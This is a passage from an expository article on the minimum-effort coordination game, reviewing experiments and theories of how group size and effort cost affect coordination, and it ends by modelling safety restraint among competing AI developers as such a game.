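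| Game for three players | c | Logit prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1/10 | 154 | Stuck at the top of the range |
| Minimum | 1/2 | 129 | Close to the prediction |
| Median | 0.1 | 150 | 157 |
| Median | 0.4 | 140 | 136 and 138 |
| Median | 0.6 | 130 | 113 |

Effort in the two minimum-effort sessions started at about the same level, between 140 and 150, and then moved in opposite directions, as predicted. Average effort in the median game also fell as the cost rose. This is weak statistical evidence because each cost had only one or two sessions. If cost had no effect, the four median sessions would still show this pattern about one time in twelve.

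In three of these six sessions, effort ended noticeably nearer an end of the range than predicted. The clearest case is the group of three at c = 1/10, where everyone settled at maximum effort after the seventh round and the noise disappeared. Goeree and Holt call this lock-in. It looks more like Crawford's fading uncertainty than a logit equilibrium, in which some players would still have chosen well below the maximum.

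Noise improves the prediction in the median game at c = 0.4. Without it, the potential is greatest when everyone chooses 110, far below what the students chose. The logit equilibrium for this game has one cluster of choices near the bottom of the range and another near the top, and about two-thirds of the students' choices were within 10 of either end. Because the choices were split this way, the average of 136 or 138 was not typical of individual players.

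*Optimization incentives and coordination failure in laboratory stag hunt games* (2001), by Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck, tested more directly how the loss from an error affects players' choices. It used three two-player games in which high effort was the better choice only if the partner was more than 80% likely to choose it. The games differed in how much a player lost by choosing the worse option. When the loss was larger, players responded more strongly to the difference in payoffs, and low effort became more common.

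Logit players would behave this way, because scaling up every difference in payoffs has the same effect as reducing μ. Less noise favours low effort in these games, since players need to be very confident that their partner will choose high effort before they choose it themselves. A theory that depends only on best replies implies no difference between the three games.

### The 1990 treatments at the estimated noise

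Anderson and colleagues' results for vanishing noise give a prediction for each of the 1990 treatments on the scale from 1 to 7. If we assume that noise is a fixed amount of money, we can also apply the 7.4 cents to these treatments. The third column of the table shows the results for the seven whole-number efforts that subjects could choose.

| 1990 treatment | Logit, no noise | Logit, μ = 7.4 cents | Observed |
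|---|---|---|---|
| Large groups, c = 1/2 | All choose 1 | 74% choose 1 | 72% chose 1 in the tenth round |
| Large groups, free effort | All choose 7 | 18% choose 7 | 96% chose 7 in the last round |
| Pairs, changing partners | 4 | Average of 4 | Median of 5, no trend |
| Pairs, fixed partners | 4 | Average of 4 | 90% reached 7 |

The figure for large groups with costly effort is close, even though the estimate comes from pairs playing a different version of the game at another university. When most people choose 1, each step up costs 10 cents and almost never raises the minimum, so how often people take that step depends only on how 10 cents compares with μ.

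When effort is free, the same noise level predicts behavior very poorly. A logit player who expects someone in the group to choose a low number gains almost nothing by choosing 7 and so chooses nearly at random, making the predicted average effort about 4.6. Real subjects evidently saw that choosing 7 could not hurt them, however small the expected gain. In a group of fifteen, the model has an equilibrium with nearly everyone choosing 7 only if μ is below about 3.9 cents. The no-noise prediction is right for this treatment, but ordinary theory predicts the same result.

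### Why fixed pairs did better

The model makes the same prediction for fixed and changing partners because, as Yi points out, it describes a single round. It leaves out any attempt to influence a partner's later choices.

In a fixed pair, this influence can be worth a lot. Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe, in *Online Appendix for “Do We All Coordinate in the Long Run?”*, work out when trying for a better equilibrium pays in a repeated game. Their reasoning also applies to the 1990 payoffs. Suppose two partners both choose 4 in the first of seven rounds and earn $1.00 each. In the second round, one tries 7 and plans to go back to 4 if it fails. A failed attempt costs that player 30 cents once. If the partner goes up too, both gain 30 cents in each of the six remaining rounds.

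The attempt is worthwhile if the partner is more than 14% likely to do the same, compared with 50% in a single round. Repetition helps much less in a group of fifteen, where each of the other fourteen members must be more than 87% likely to raise their effort, compared with 95% in a single round. Keeping the same group together therefore makes pairs much more willing to try high effort but has little effect on large groups, so using only fixed groups makes the effect of size look larger than it is.

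Many people do seem to make such attempts. Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2022), in *Leading to Efficient Coordination*, asked players in a repeated minimum-effort game what minimum they expected from the others. Many systematically chose more than that. If they had only been making the best reply to their own forecast, as in Crawford's learning model, they would have chosen the minimum they expected.

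### Group size at a fixed cost

The 1990 experiment tested no group sizes between two and fourteen. Marc Knez and Colin Camerer tested groups of up to six, with c = 1/2, in *Creating expectational assets in the laboratory* (1994). Goeree and Holt report that coordination got steadily worse as groups grew, with the largest loss of efficiency between two players and three.

Knez and Camerer's explanation is that each person in a pair needs to think only about what the other believes about them, whereas with a third player, everyone must also think about what the other two believe about each other.

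The logit equilibrium gives the same pattern without any such change in reasoning. On the scale from 110 to 170, with μ = 7.4 and c = 1/2, average effort is 140 in a pair, 129 in a group of three and 125 in a group of six. Adding a third player lowers average effort by 11, while adding three more lowers it by only another 4.

The two explanations make different predictions at other effort costs. In the logit account, a group of three can still coordinate well if the effort cost is low. The session at c = 1/10 supports this, since all the players reached the top of the effort range. Adding a third player doesn't by itself ruin coordination, though the extra complexity could still matter when the effort cost is high.

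### Larger groups that coordinated

The strongest evidence against a fixed limit on group size comes from ten-round games that Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann ran in Copenhagen in 2006, with 170 subjects in groups of four, six and nine. Effort ranged from 1 to 7, and c was 1/2. They report in *Maximum effort in the minimum-effort game* (2010) that groups often reached the highest effort, even groups of six.

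With six players nc is 3, so the logit equilibrium is close to the bottom of the range when noise is low. More noise would raise average effort but could never bring a whole group to 7. Engelmann and Normann's groups did much better than groups in earlier experiments that used the same design in other countries. Within their own experiment, groups with a higher share of Danish subjects had higher minimum efforts. Who is playing can evidently matter a great deal even when n, c and the rules stay the same. Crawford's model can account for this with a higher starting effort or smaller differences in beliefs, but these have to be measured first.

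Seven years later, Gärtner and colleagues tested 78 groups of four at the University of Copenhagen, with much worse results. By the last round, 55 groups had settled at a minimum of 1 and only seven at a minimum of 7. The effort cost was higher, at 2/3, but the groups were smaller, so nc was 2.7, slightly lower than in the earlier groups of six. The threshold at nc = 1 therefore can't explain the difference. Location can't either, because both experiments took place in Copenhagen.

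Gärtner and colleagues also varied the stakes and the number of rounds. Some groups played for five times as much money per round as others, which for logit players is the same as cutting μ to a fifth. Less noise should have pushed these groups closer to effort 1, but their final minimum was higher, at 2.2 compared with 2.0. The difference is small, and most groups were already at the lowest effort, so this is a weak test of the noise explanation.

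The number of rounds made little difference either. The final minimum averaged 2.0 after ten rounds and 2.2 after fifty. Players quickly stopped trying to raise the minimum, though they rarely chose an effort below the previous round's minimum. These results contrast with those of an experiment that Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl-Martin Ehrhart published in 1998. Groups of eight at the University of Karlsruhe played for 10, 30 or 90 rounds, with efforts from 1 to 9 and c = 1/2. Gärtner and colleagues give these averages from that experiment.

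| Rounds | Average effort | Average group minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 90 | 7.5 | 6.7 |

The results from the 90-round groups conflict sharply with the logit equilibrium. In that equilibrium, a pair at c = 1/2 has an average effort of exactly 5 on this scale, and a larger group has a lower average, whatever the value of μ. Yet the groups of eight averaged 7.5. Players with many rounds ahead may have been willing to accept small losses in some of them. Berninghaus and Ehrhart also reduced the stakes per round as they added rounds, so each attempt to raise the minimum cost little, and players could revise their choices as often as they liked within a round.

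It is unclear how general this result is. Berninghaus and Ehrhart had only six groups in each treatment. Gärtner and colleagues had 17 to 21, and at least a 94% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one between 10 and 30 rounds. But their players could revise each choice only once and faced a higher effort cost, and either difference might have removed the advantage of a longer game.

### Starting small or starting cheap

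A large group may also do well if its members first learn to coordinate under easier conditions. In 2006, Roberto Weber published an experiment in which groups started small and grew gradually to twelve members. Romero (2011), in *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, reports that the groups that had grown could sustain high effort, but groups that began with twelve members never reached it. Both kinds of group ended up the same size, so size alone cannot explain the difference. The result fits Crawford's view that uncertainty is most harmful early. A small group can settle on high effort first, and newcomers then have a good idea of what to expect.

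Romero found a similar effect by changing the effort cost. When the cost started low and rose to c = 1/2, groups chose high effort 85% of the time. When it started high and fell to 1/2, they did so only 13% of the time, but this rose to 69% after the cost was cut further and then returned to 1/2.

These results are consistent with a logit model that has two effort levels, because such a model can have a high and a low solution at the same cost. Romero proved that a change in cost can have lasting effects if μ is below

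((n − 1)/n)^n

where μ is measured relative to the gap between the two efforts. The limit is 0.25 for a pair and 0.30 for a group of three, and it approaches 0.37 in very large groups. At a given level of noise, larger groups are therefore more likely to depend on their history.

### Group identity

In *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection* (2011), Roy Chen and Yan Chen asked whether a shared identity could overcome a high effort cost. They used the same game as Goeree and Holt, with c = 3/4, but their 216 subjects played it for 50 rounds. In most sessions, they first divided twelve people into a red team and a green team. Subjects still played in pairs with changing partners, so the experiment is about group identity, not large groups.

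Team colours alone had no significant effect. In some sessions, team members first used an online chat to work out which of two artists had painted a pair of pictures. In the three sessions where they then played only with their own teammates, effort rose to the top of the range. Average effort over the 50 rounds was about 24 higher than in the sessions without teams. Subjects who had asked their teammates more questions during the chat later chose higher efforts with them.

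But teammates had only five possible partners, while subjects without teams had eleven. Chen and Chen acknowledge that having fewer possible partners might itself have made subjects care more about them.

The sessions without teams also repeated Goeree and Holt's high-cost treatment. Chen and Chen report that these sessions reproduced its result, since the final distribution of choices did not differ significantly from the original. But the match is loose. Average effort over all 50 rounds was 139, compared with a logit value of 126, and in one session effort converged to the highest level. Late in the game, the lower effort in a pair was 170 about as often as it was 110.

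Part of the gap may arise because each unit of payoff was worth about 0.3 cents instead of 1 cent. If noise is constant in money terms, the average predicted by the logit model rises to around 137, close to the observed figure. But the model also predicts choices spread across the range, whereas these subjects' choices increasingly clustered at its two ends.

Chen and Chen explain the effect of identity by adding concern for others to the potential. In their model, a player gives weight α to the average payoff of the other players and 1 − α to their own. Everyone shares the same minimum, so its value to the player does not change, but the player's own effort cost now counts only in part. With little noise, high effort wins if

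nc(1 − α) < 1

For a pair at c = 3/4, α has to be above 1/3. For the 1990 groups of sixteen at c = 1/2, it has to be above 7/8. The second threshold is much higher, but the concern required for each other person is nearly the same. Players must care about a partner's payoff half as much as their own in the pair, and about every other member's payoff 47% as much as their own in the group of sixteen. So the model implies that identity could help large groups if people's concern for each teammate did not weaken as the team grew, but an experiment with pairs cannot show whether that concern weakens.

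### What else changes with group size

Few of these experiments isolate the effect of group size. Knez and Camerer come closest, with several sizes at one effort cost. Engelmann and Normann also kept the cost constant, but some of their groups saw everyone's choices while others saw only the minimum. In the 1990 experiment, the order of play, and sometimes the matching, changed along with group size. Goeree and Holt used changing partners for both pairs and groups of three, but at different effort costs. Weber's groups differed in how they had reached twelve members. Di Girolamo and Drouvelis (2015), in *The role of gender composition and size of the group*, studied size together with the mix of men and women. The remaining experiments examine effort cost, history, identity or the length of the game and do not compare group sizes.

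Much of the later work that cites Goeree and Holt is about ways to help groups coordinate, such as communication, leadership and sanctions. Two papers from 2025 continue in this direction. Jasmina Arifovic, Herbert Dawid and Mariam Nanumyan studied social influence in a minimum-effort game, and Alejandro Caparrós, Esther Blanco and Michael Finus studied how institutions form in weakest-link games.

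A more informative test of the theories would use a large group with an effort cost that is positive but small enough to keep nc below 1, such as c = 1/32 for sixteen players. The logit equilibrium with little noise would then be near the highest effort, while evolutionary stability would still select the lowest. The large groups in the 1990 experiments could not separate the theories because their nc was either 0 or at least 7.

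## Other explanations of the group-size effect

Large groups could fall to low effort even if their members made no errors. Some theories attribute the fall to how players reason before anyone moves, and others to small doubts about the payoffs. Most of them make the same prediction as the logit equilibrium for the large groups tested in 1990, whose effort cost was high for their size. The predictions differ more for large groups with a low effort cost.

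### Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten's theory puts payoff dominance first, so it selects the highest effort in a group of any size. Group size matters only in their second criterion, risk dominance. As van Damme and Carlsson (1993) explain in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, this criterion starts with an imagined observer who knows that everyone will end up choosing the same effort, high or low, but doesn't know which.

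The observer supposes that each player thinks of the others as a block, who will all choose high effort with some probability and will otherwise all choose low. This probability differs from player to player, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A player chooses high effort if it is above the effort cost c, so the observer expects each player to do so with probability 1 − c. High effort is risk dominant if it is the best reply to n − 1 others who choose it independently with that probability:

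(1 − c)^(n−1) > c

In this explanation, each player assumes the others will all act alike, while the observer treats the players as independent. Van Damme and Carlsson consider such assumptions somewhat ad hoc, and other assumptions give different answers. The table shows the effort cost below which each of four rules selects high effort.

| Selection rule | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
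| Losses of a lone deviator (Güth) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Risk dominance (Harsanyi and Selten) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Global games | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Best reply to coin-flippers (Güth and Kalkofen) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.00003 |

All four give the same result for pairs. Werner Güth's rule compares only what one player would lose by deviating from each equilibrium, so it implies no group-size effect. Güth acknowledged that this might be a major deficiency.

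Harsanyi and Selten's theory predicted first-round choices poorly in the 1990 experiments, with or without payoff dominance, although players who can reason their way to an equilibrium should start there. Crawford reports that in re-matched pairs, the version without payoff dominance correctly predicted the choices of 17% of subjects, little better than the 14% expected from a random guess among seven efforts. That version predicts an effort of 4 because risk dominance is neutral in a pair at c = 1/2, so the theory falls back on the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose any effort. In three games where payoffs depended on the median, the success rates were 15%, 41% and 52%.

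Selection theories can also predict too little cooperation. Bolle and Spiller (2021), in *Cooperation against all predictions*, studied four stag hunts with four players each. Three prominent selection theories favoured the no-cooperation equilibrium in every game, yet subjects cooperated between 70.3% and 99.7% of the time. In a related discussion paper, Bolle notes that contribution rates in experiments rarely come close to the selected equilibrium or any other. Intermediate rates are easier to reconcile with noisy choice than with exact equilibrium, but rates near 100% are a problem for any theory that favours low effort in these games.

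### Global games

In Van Damme and Carlsson's own approach, players have slightly different information about the payoffs. In their version of Rousseau's story, the value of hunting alone, x, depends on how many hares are in the forest. Each hunter estimates x with a small random error. A stag hunt succeeds only if everyone joins, and a successful hunt is worth 1 to each hunter.

A hunter whose estimate is above 1 hunts hares whatever the others do. A hunter whose estimate is just below 1 thinks someone else's is quite likely to be above 1, and so hunts hares too. This makes hares the better choice at slightly lower estimates as well, and the same reasoning then applies to estimates slightly lower still.

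This reasoning stops at 1/n. If a hunter's estimate is exactly at the point where everyone switches from stag to hares, the others will all hunt stag only if their estimates are all lower. Since the errors are alike, each of the n hunters is equally likely to have the highest estimate, so this happens with probability 1/n. Hares are therefore better whenever x is above 1/n. The same reasoning upwards from estimates below 0, where stag is always better, also stops at 1/n. The result holds for errors of any size, as long as there are some.

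If x is read as the effort cost, this threshold is the same as the one in the logit equilibrium with vanishing noise. *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann, 2013) extends it to many effort levels and unequal players. Players choose high effort if their effort costs add up to less than 1, regardless of how the errors are distributed or which part of the payoffs is uncertain. Three players with a cost of 0.1 each could therefore sustain high effort with a fourth whose cost was 0.6, but not with one whose cost was 0.8.

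The direction of the group-size effect depends on how many hunters the stag hunt needs. Suppose it needs four, however many are present. At the switching point in a group of n, the number of others who join is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1, so at least three join with probability (n − 3)/n. This is 1/4 in a group of four and 13/16 in a group of sixteen, so players in the larger group are more willing to hunt stag. De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni (2026), in *Group size as selection device*, find a similar effect when players are unsure how large the group is. In their example, people join a new online platform only if they expect enough potential members.

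The global-games argument requires many steps of reasoning. If the hunters' estimates never differ by more than 0.02, each step can move the switching point by at most 0.02. A hunter in a large group who estimates x at 0.5 then needs at least 25 steps to rule out the stag. Crawford doubts that people reason this far, in or outside the laboratory. But Basteck and colleagues cite experiments by Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels in which the theory was useful for predicting behaviour.

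The prediction may hold without such long chains of reasoning about signals. In *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice*, Morris and Yang let players decide how much to learn about the payoffs, but assume they can't perfectly distinguish almost identical situations. The probability that a player invests then changes smoothly with the situation. As information becomes very easy to acquire, players again act as if every proportion of others investing were equally likely.

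### Errors in effort

Carlsson and Ganslandt (1998), in *Noisy Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, add noise to players' efforts instead of their information. Each player chooses an intended effort, and the actual effort differs from it by a small random error. A version of the paper appears in Ganslandt's thesis, *Multi Market Competition and Coordination in Games* (1997).

A player who raises their intended effort slightly loses c for each extra unit, and raises the minimum only if their actual effort is the lowest. The players' chances of being lowest sum to 1. If nc is above 1, at least one player must therefore have a chance below c and would do better to aim lower. If nc is below 1, at least one has a chance above c and would do better to aim higher. As the errors vanish, all efforts therefore end up at the bottom of the range when nc is above 1 and at the top when it is below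 1.

Ganslandt relates this to Bengt Holmström's work on free-riding in teams. Without noise, a player who drops below a common effort is certain to be the lowest and loses by it. With noise, someone else may be the lowest anyway, so slacking sometimes brings no loss.

Carlsson and Ganslandt's model is closer to the logit equilibrium than to a global game, but its errors don't become rarer when they reduce a player's payoff more. In any group of more than two, there is a range of effort costs where high effort is risk dominant but the model predicts low effort, because nc, the number of players times the effort cost, is above 1. Ganslandt proposes an experiment in this range, which for sixteen players lies between 0.06 and 0.13.

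### When private information changes nothing

Carlsson and Ganslandt, and Anderson and colleagues, suggest that the noise in their models could represent slight uncertainty about payoffs or productivity. Asheim and Yoo studied a game with only this uncertainty and no errors, in which players have independent private types. As the differences between players shrink, the range of equilibrium payoffs approaches the range in the original game, so everything from the lowest common effort to the highest remains possible.

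Van Damme and Carlsson's paper has a simple example of why independence matters. Suppose each hunter has a small, independent chance ε of meeting a hare so tempting that they leave the hunt. The others can still hunt stag in equilibrium if

(1 − ε)^(n−1) ≥ c

where c is now the effort of hunting the stag. With sixteen hunters and ε = 1%, this is possible for any c up to 0.86, compared with 0.06 in the global game. A hunter who sees no hare has no reason to think that the others are close to giving up. In a global game, hunters who are near the switching point know that the others are probably near it too.

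With ε fixed at 1% and c = 1/2, the condition fails once there are 70 hunters. But if ε shrinks towards 0 before the group grows, the hunt can succeed in a group of any size. Vanishing private doubts therefore produce a group-size effect only if they are correlated in the right way.

Li (2023), in *Coordinating with Incomplete Information*, tested the effect of private information about effort costs on 80 undergraduates playing in pairs. Some knew their partner's cost and others knew only the distribution it came from. The results suggest some differences in early rounds, but efforts in later rounds were similar whether or not players knew their partner's cost. This fits Asheim and Yoo's result, although the experiment used pairs and the cost differences were not small.

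### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

According to Knez and Camerer, the drop between two players and three occurs because each player must then also consider what the other two believe about each other. A player with no good basis for assigning probabilities to those beliefs faces ambiguity, and may give extra weight to the worst case, in which somebody chooses low effort.

Each player has (n − 1)(n − 2) of these third-party beliefs to consider. That is 0 in a pair, 2 in a group of three, 6 in a group of four and 210 in a group of sixteen. The idea therefore implies a break between two players and three, but its prediction for larger groups is less clear. Adding a fourth player should matter little if ambiguity is simply present or absent, but effort should keep falling as groups grow if ambiguity increases with the number of beliefs.

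Any ambiguity was too weak to matter in Goeree and Holt's groups of three at c = 1/10, and it should soon fade when the same people play together repeatedly. After ten rounds in which everyone in a fixed group has chosen 7, the members have better evidence about each other than they could get by reasoning about beliefs.

### Limited depth of reasoning

People may also think only a few steps ahead. In the cognitive hierarchy model that Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, some players choose at random. Others take one step of reasoning and make the best reply to random choice. Players who take more steps make the best reply to a mixture of all the simpler types. In many experiments, players take about 1.5 steps on average, which implies that 22% of them choose at random.

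With seven effort levels and c = 1/2, the best reply to random choice is 4 in a pair, 3 in a group of three, 2 in groups of four or five, and 1 in larger groups. The model therefore implies a strong group-size effect without any learning. In a group of sixteen, players who take more steps also choose 1, so the model predicts that about 81% of players will choose 1 in the first round, but only 2% did in the 1990 groups of that size.

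Cartwright suggests that players may think of the others as a single opponent. The one-step choice is then 4 in a group of any size, which would explain why first-round choices didn't fall with group size. But at least 65% of subjects at each large-group size chose 5 or more, so this version also predicts choices that are too low.

Effort cost is another difficulty for the cognitive hierarchy model. In Goeree and Holt's pairs, a player who reasons one step ahead would choose an effort of 155 at c = 1/4 and 125 at c = 3/4, but first-round choices did not differ significantly between the two costs. Limited reasoning may still partly explain why people ignore group size at first, but the cognitive hierarchy model does not describe their first choices.

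### Can quantal response fit anything?

A theory that allows errors can become too flexible to test. Haile and colleagues proved that if the error distribution is unrestricted, some quantal response equilibrium fits any behaviour in a single game, provided every option has some chance of being chosen.

Sixteen players each choose between two effort levels, with c = 1/2. If each chooses high effort with probability p, the expected return to high effort is p¹⁵ − 1/2. Each player's payoff from high effort also includes a private disturbance with mean zero. A player chooses high effort when the sum of the expected return and the disturbance is positive. The table gives disturbances that turn three very different kinds of behaviour into equilibria.

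| Share choosing high effort | Expected return | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.50 | +0.9 with probability 10%, −0.1 with probability 90% |
| 50% | −0.50 | +0.6 or −0.6, equally likely |
| 90% | −0.29 | +0.3 with probability 90%, −2.7 with probability 10% |

In the last row, nine players in ten receive a disturbance of 0.3, which just outweighs the expected loss of 0.29, so nine in ten choose high effort, as everyone expects. This theory is so flexible that it could also have explained the behavior of the large groups of 1990 if they had stayed near the top.

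The construction still works if the disturbances to different options must be independent, or if they must have the same distribution but may be correlated. Requiring both independence and the same distribution does restrict behaviour. With two options, the one with the higher expected payoff must then be chosen more often, which rules out the last two rows.

Even the logit formula can be hard to refute with a single game. In this example, it can match any share of high effort below one-half with a suitable μ. A share of 10%, for instance, needs a μ of about 0.23. A good fit to one large-group treatment is therefore weak evidence for the logit equilibrium if the researcher chose μ to fit that treatment.

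### Restricting the errors

Haile and colleagues did not reject the theory but wanted tests of it to use explicit assumptions about errors. An early draft of their paper prompted Goeree, Holt and Palfrey to propose one approach in 2005, which they called *regular* quantal response equilibrium. In it, players choose every option with a positive probability that changes smoothly with payoffs. They choose an option more often if its expected payoff alone rises, and within a game they choose options with higher expected payoffs more often than those with lower ones.

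These conditions are enough to derive a group-size effect without the logit formula. Let σ(D) be the probability that a player chooses high effort when it pays D more than low effort on average. In a symmetric equilibrium,

p = σ(p^(n−1) − c)

Raising n lowers the right-hand side for every p between 0 and 1, so the highest solution falls or disappears and the lowest solution falls. This assumes only that people respond to a given payoff difference the same way in small and large groups. If σ could change with n, the model could again fit anything.

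To make numerical predictions, researchers also have to use the same μ in different games, and the results are mixed. Haile and colleagues cite an experiment by Monica Capra and others in which a single error distribution accounts for how behaviour changes with the payoffs. But Goeree, Holt and Palfrey formally tested a fixed distribution in private-value auctions and rejected it. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed distribution predicts poorly across a range of games and suggested that noise varies with the scale of the payoffs. Other estimates change as players gain experience.

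Goeree and Holt's noise estimate of 7.4 cents has also had mixed success in minimum-effort games. There is therefore stronger evidence that people respond to the risk of one another's errors than that a single level of noise applies across games.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

An informative experiment would vary n while keeping nc fixed. For example, a pair at c = 1/4 and a group of sixteen at c = 1/32 both have nc = 1/2. The table gives predicted average effort for these two cases and for sixteen players at the cost used in 1990. In these predictions, effort can take any value from 1 to 7, and each unit of the minimum is worth 20 cents.

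| Theory | Pair, c = 1/4 | Sixteen, c = 1/32 | Sixteen, c = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, μ = 7.4 cents | 6.2 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Logit, all payoffs ten times as large | 6.9 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| Global games | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| One step of reasoning | 5.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

At ordinary laboratory stakes, the logit equilibrium predicts much lower effort in the group of sixteen than in the pair, even though nc is the same in both. A result near 4 would therefore not be evidence against the logit equilibrium. A convincing test of the nc = 1 threshold would need high stakes.

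Goeree and Holt's data allow a small comparison of this kind, because nc was 1.5 for both their pairs at c = 3/4 and their groups of three at c = 1/2. Both ended close to their logit predictions, but the group sizes are too similar for this to be much of a test.

Scaling all the payoffs tests the role of noise more directly. In a logit equilibrium, larger stakes should raise effort in the group of sixteen at c = 1/32 and lower it at c = 1/2. The other theories in the table predict no change. Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck found the predicted response to larger losses from errors, but Gärtner and colleagues did not find it with larger stakes. Neither experiment included a large group with nc below 1, where larger stakes should raise effort.

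Asking players about their beliefs can show whether the problem lies in what they expect or in how they respond to it. In the logit equilibrium, beliefs are correct on average and choices scatter around the best reply. In Crawford's model, players' forecasts differ, and each player makes the best reply to their own forecast. Ambiguity should make players choose less than their stated forecasts justify. Feri and colleagues found that many players chose *more* than the minimum they expected, which is evidence against both exact best replies and strong caution. However, their players met repeatedly and may have been trying to lead the group to higher choices.

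Experimenters would not have to guess at players' beliefs if the opponents were machines with a known error rate. The experiments on group size by Van Huyck and colleagues, Knez and Camerer, and Engelmann and Normann all used human groups. An experimenter could instead compare play against one machine that chooses high effort 54% of the time with play against fifteen that each do so 96% of the time. The chance that all the opponents choose high effort is the same in both cases, so logit players would behave identically. If people chose high effort more often with the fifteen machines, they would be underestimating how quickly small error rates add up.

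Machine opponents would also allow a test that Haile and colleagues recommend, which does not depend on the logit formula. The experimenter removes some effort levels while the opponents' behaviour stays the same. If the disturbances to the remaining options do not change, people should choose each of those options at least as often as before. This is harder to test with human opponents, because they may also react to the change.

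## Restraint among AI developers as a minimum-effort game

Suppose the players are the companies building the most capable AI systems, and effort is restraint, such as scaling up more slowly, spending more on safety, or delaying a release until testing is finished. If one careless developer can cause a catastrophe that harms everyone, the group minimum is the restraint of the least careful developer capable of causing it. Any restraint beyond that level costs the other developers money and makes nobody safer.

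Let b be the cost to a developer of one unit of restraint, and let a be the developer's own gain, excluding benefits to the public, when the group minimum rises by one unit. The effort cost c is then b/a. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives reasons to expect that b is positive and a is fairly small. Firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that prioritize speed, and many of AI's harms affect other people, so a company has less reason to prevent them.

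Noise stands for misjudgement. A developer may misjudge how dangerous a new system is, what its rivals are doing, or what its own systems can do.

The conditions in the next four subsections are derivations from the theory of the minimum-effort game, not results from published research on AI.

### When restraint costs ground to rivals

In the laboratory game, a player pays for effort whatever the others do. A developer that slows down mostly loses ground to its rivals, and it loses none if they slow down equally. Its payoff is then closer to

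a·min(e₁, …, eₙ) − b·(eᵢ − average effort of the others)

The others' restraint now helps the developer directly, but the developer can't control it, so its own incentives are unchanged. Only the value of joint restraint changes, and the developers now lose nothing when they all show restraint. There are three cases.

- If c is above 1, each developer gains by cutting its restraint even when all the others hold back, although all of them would be better off if everyone held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
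- If c is between 1/n and 1, holding back is each developer's best choice as long as all the others do so too. This makes it an assurance game, like the stag hunt. But the potential is greatest at the lowest restraint, so doubts and errors tend to pull the group down.
- If c is below 1/n, the potential is greatest at the highest restraint.

The middle range runs from 1/2 to 1 with two developers and from 1/10 to 1 with ten. Therefore, even if the AI race is an assurance game, a large group of developers might not hold back.

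### How many developers can hold back together

The condition nc < 1 is the same as n < a/b. If joint restraint is worth ten times what it costs each developer, the potential favours high restraint with up to nine developers. If the benefit doubles or the cost halves, the limit rises to nineteen. In the large groups of the 1990 experiment, a/b was only 2.

The limit assumes very little noise. With more noise, restraint can fail in much smaller groups, as in the logit prediction for sixteen players at c = 1/32, where a/b is 32.

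### Developers who differ

Real developers have different costs and benefits. Dividing each developer's payoff by its own benefit leaves its best choices unchanged. If rᵢ = bᵢ/aᵢ is developer i's cost-to-benefit ratio, the rescaled game has the potential

V = min(e₁, …, eₙ) − (r₁e₁ + … + rₙeₙ)

When everyone chooses the same restraint e, the potential equals e(1 − r₁ − … − rₙ). It therefore favours high restraint if the ratios add up to less than 1, the same condition that Basteck and colleagues found for global games.

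Suppose four developers each gain 20 from a unit of joint restraint and give up 3 for it, so their ratios are 0.15. A fifth developer, which thinks the danger is exaggerated, expects to gain only 4 and gives up 2, so its ratio is 0.5.

| Situation | Sum of ratios | Restraint the potential favours |
|---|---|---|
| The first four alone | 0.60 | High |
| All five | 1.10 | Low |
| All five, with one of the first four paid 0.5 per unit of restraint | 1.08 | Low |
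| All five, with the fifth paid 0.5 per unit of restraint | 0.98 | High |
| The fifth merged with one of the others | 0.66 | High |

The fifth developer would still hold back if it were sure the others would, because its ratio is below 1. But it has less to lose from a mistake, and the other four have to allow for that. Suppose restraint has two levels, one unit apart, and μ is 20% of each developer's own benefit. The first four alone have a logit equilibrium in which each holds back 98% of the time. When the fifth joins, the only remaining equilibrium is one in which the first four each hold back 32% of the time and the fifth 8%.

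The same payment lowers the sum five times as much when it goes to the fifth developer, because that developer's benefit is a fifth as large. Payments for restraint therefore have the most effect when they go to the developers that see the least benefit in restraint, which may be politically awkward.

If developers do not know one another's ratios, Li's analysis of the potential suggests that effort is lower only at first.

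### Changing the conditions

Making developers liable for harm to others could lower c by raising a, while subsidies or penalties could lower it by reducing b. Suppose ten developers each gain 10 from a unit of joint restraint (a) and pay 4 for it (b), so c is 0.4 and nc is 4. Fining developers for each unit by which they fall short of an agreed level reduces their net cost of restraint. The fine must exceed 3 per unit to bring nc below 1, and a fine above 4 would make restraint the best choice whatever the others did.

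Reducing the number of developers that decide independently also works. If two identical developers merge and set one level of restraint, the benefit and the cost both double, so their ratio stays the same, but it enters the sum once instead of twice. If the two have different ratios, the merged company's ratio lies between them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) likewise recommended encouraging teams to merge.

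Even without merging, developers can reduce the number who determine the minimum if some of them bind themselves to match the lowest restraint among the rest. Those who do so never hold back more than the group minimum, so others' mistakes cannot waste their effort. If six of ten developers make this promise, only the other four determine the minimum, and the condition becomes 4c < 1. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) studies such binding promises and concludes that they offer a way to overcome a lack of trust in weakest-link games. This works only if the promise is enforceable and the developers can observe one another's restraint.

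Another possibility is to tolerate some defectors. If ten developers each independently hold back 95% of the time, all ten do so 60% of the time, but at least eight do so 99% of the time. How much this helps depends on who receives the benefit when only eight need to hold back.

- If everyone benefits, including defectors, the potential is greatest when exactly eight hold back, provided that 8c is below 1. The limit on c rises only from 0.10 to 0.125, and two developers free-ride.
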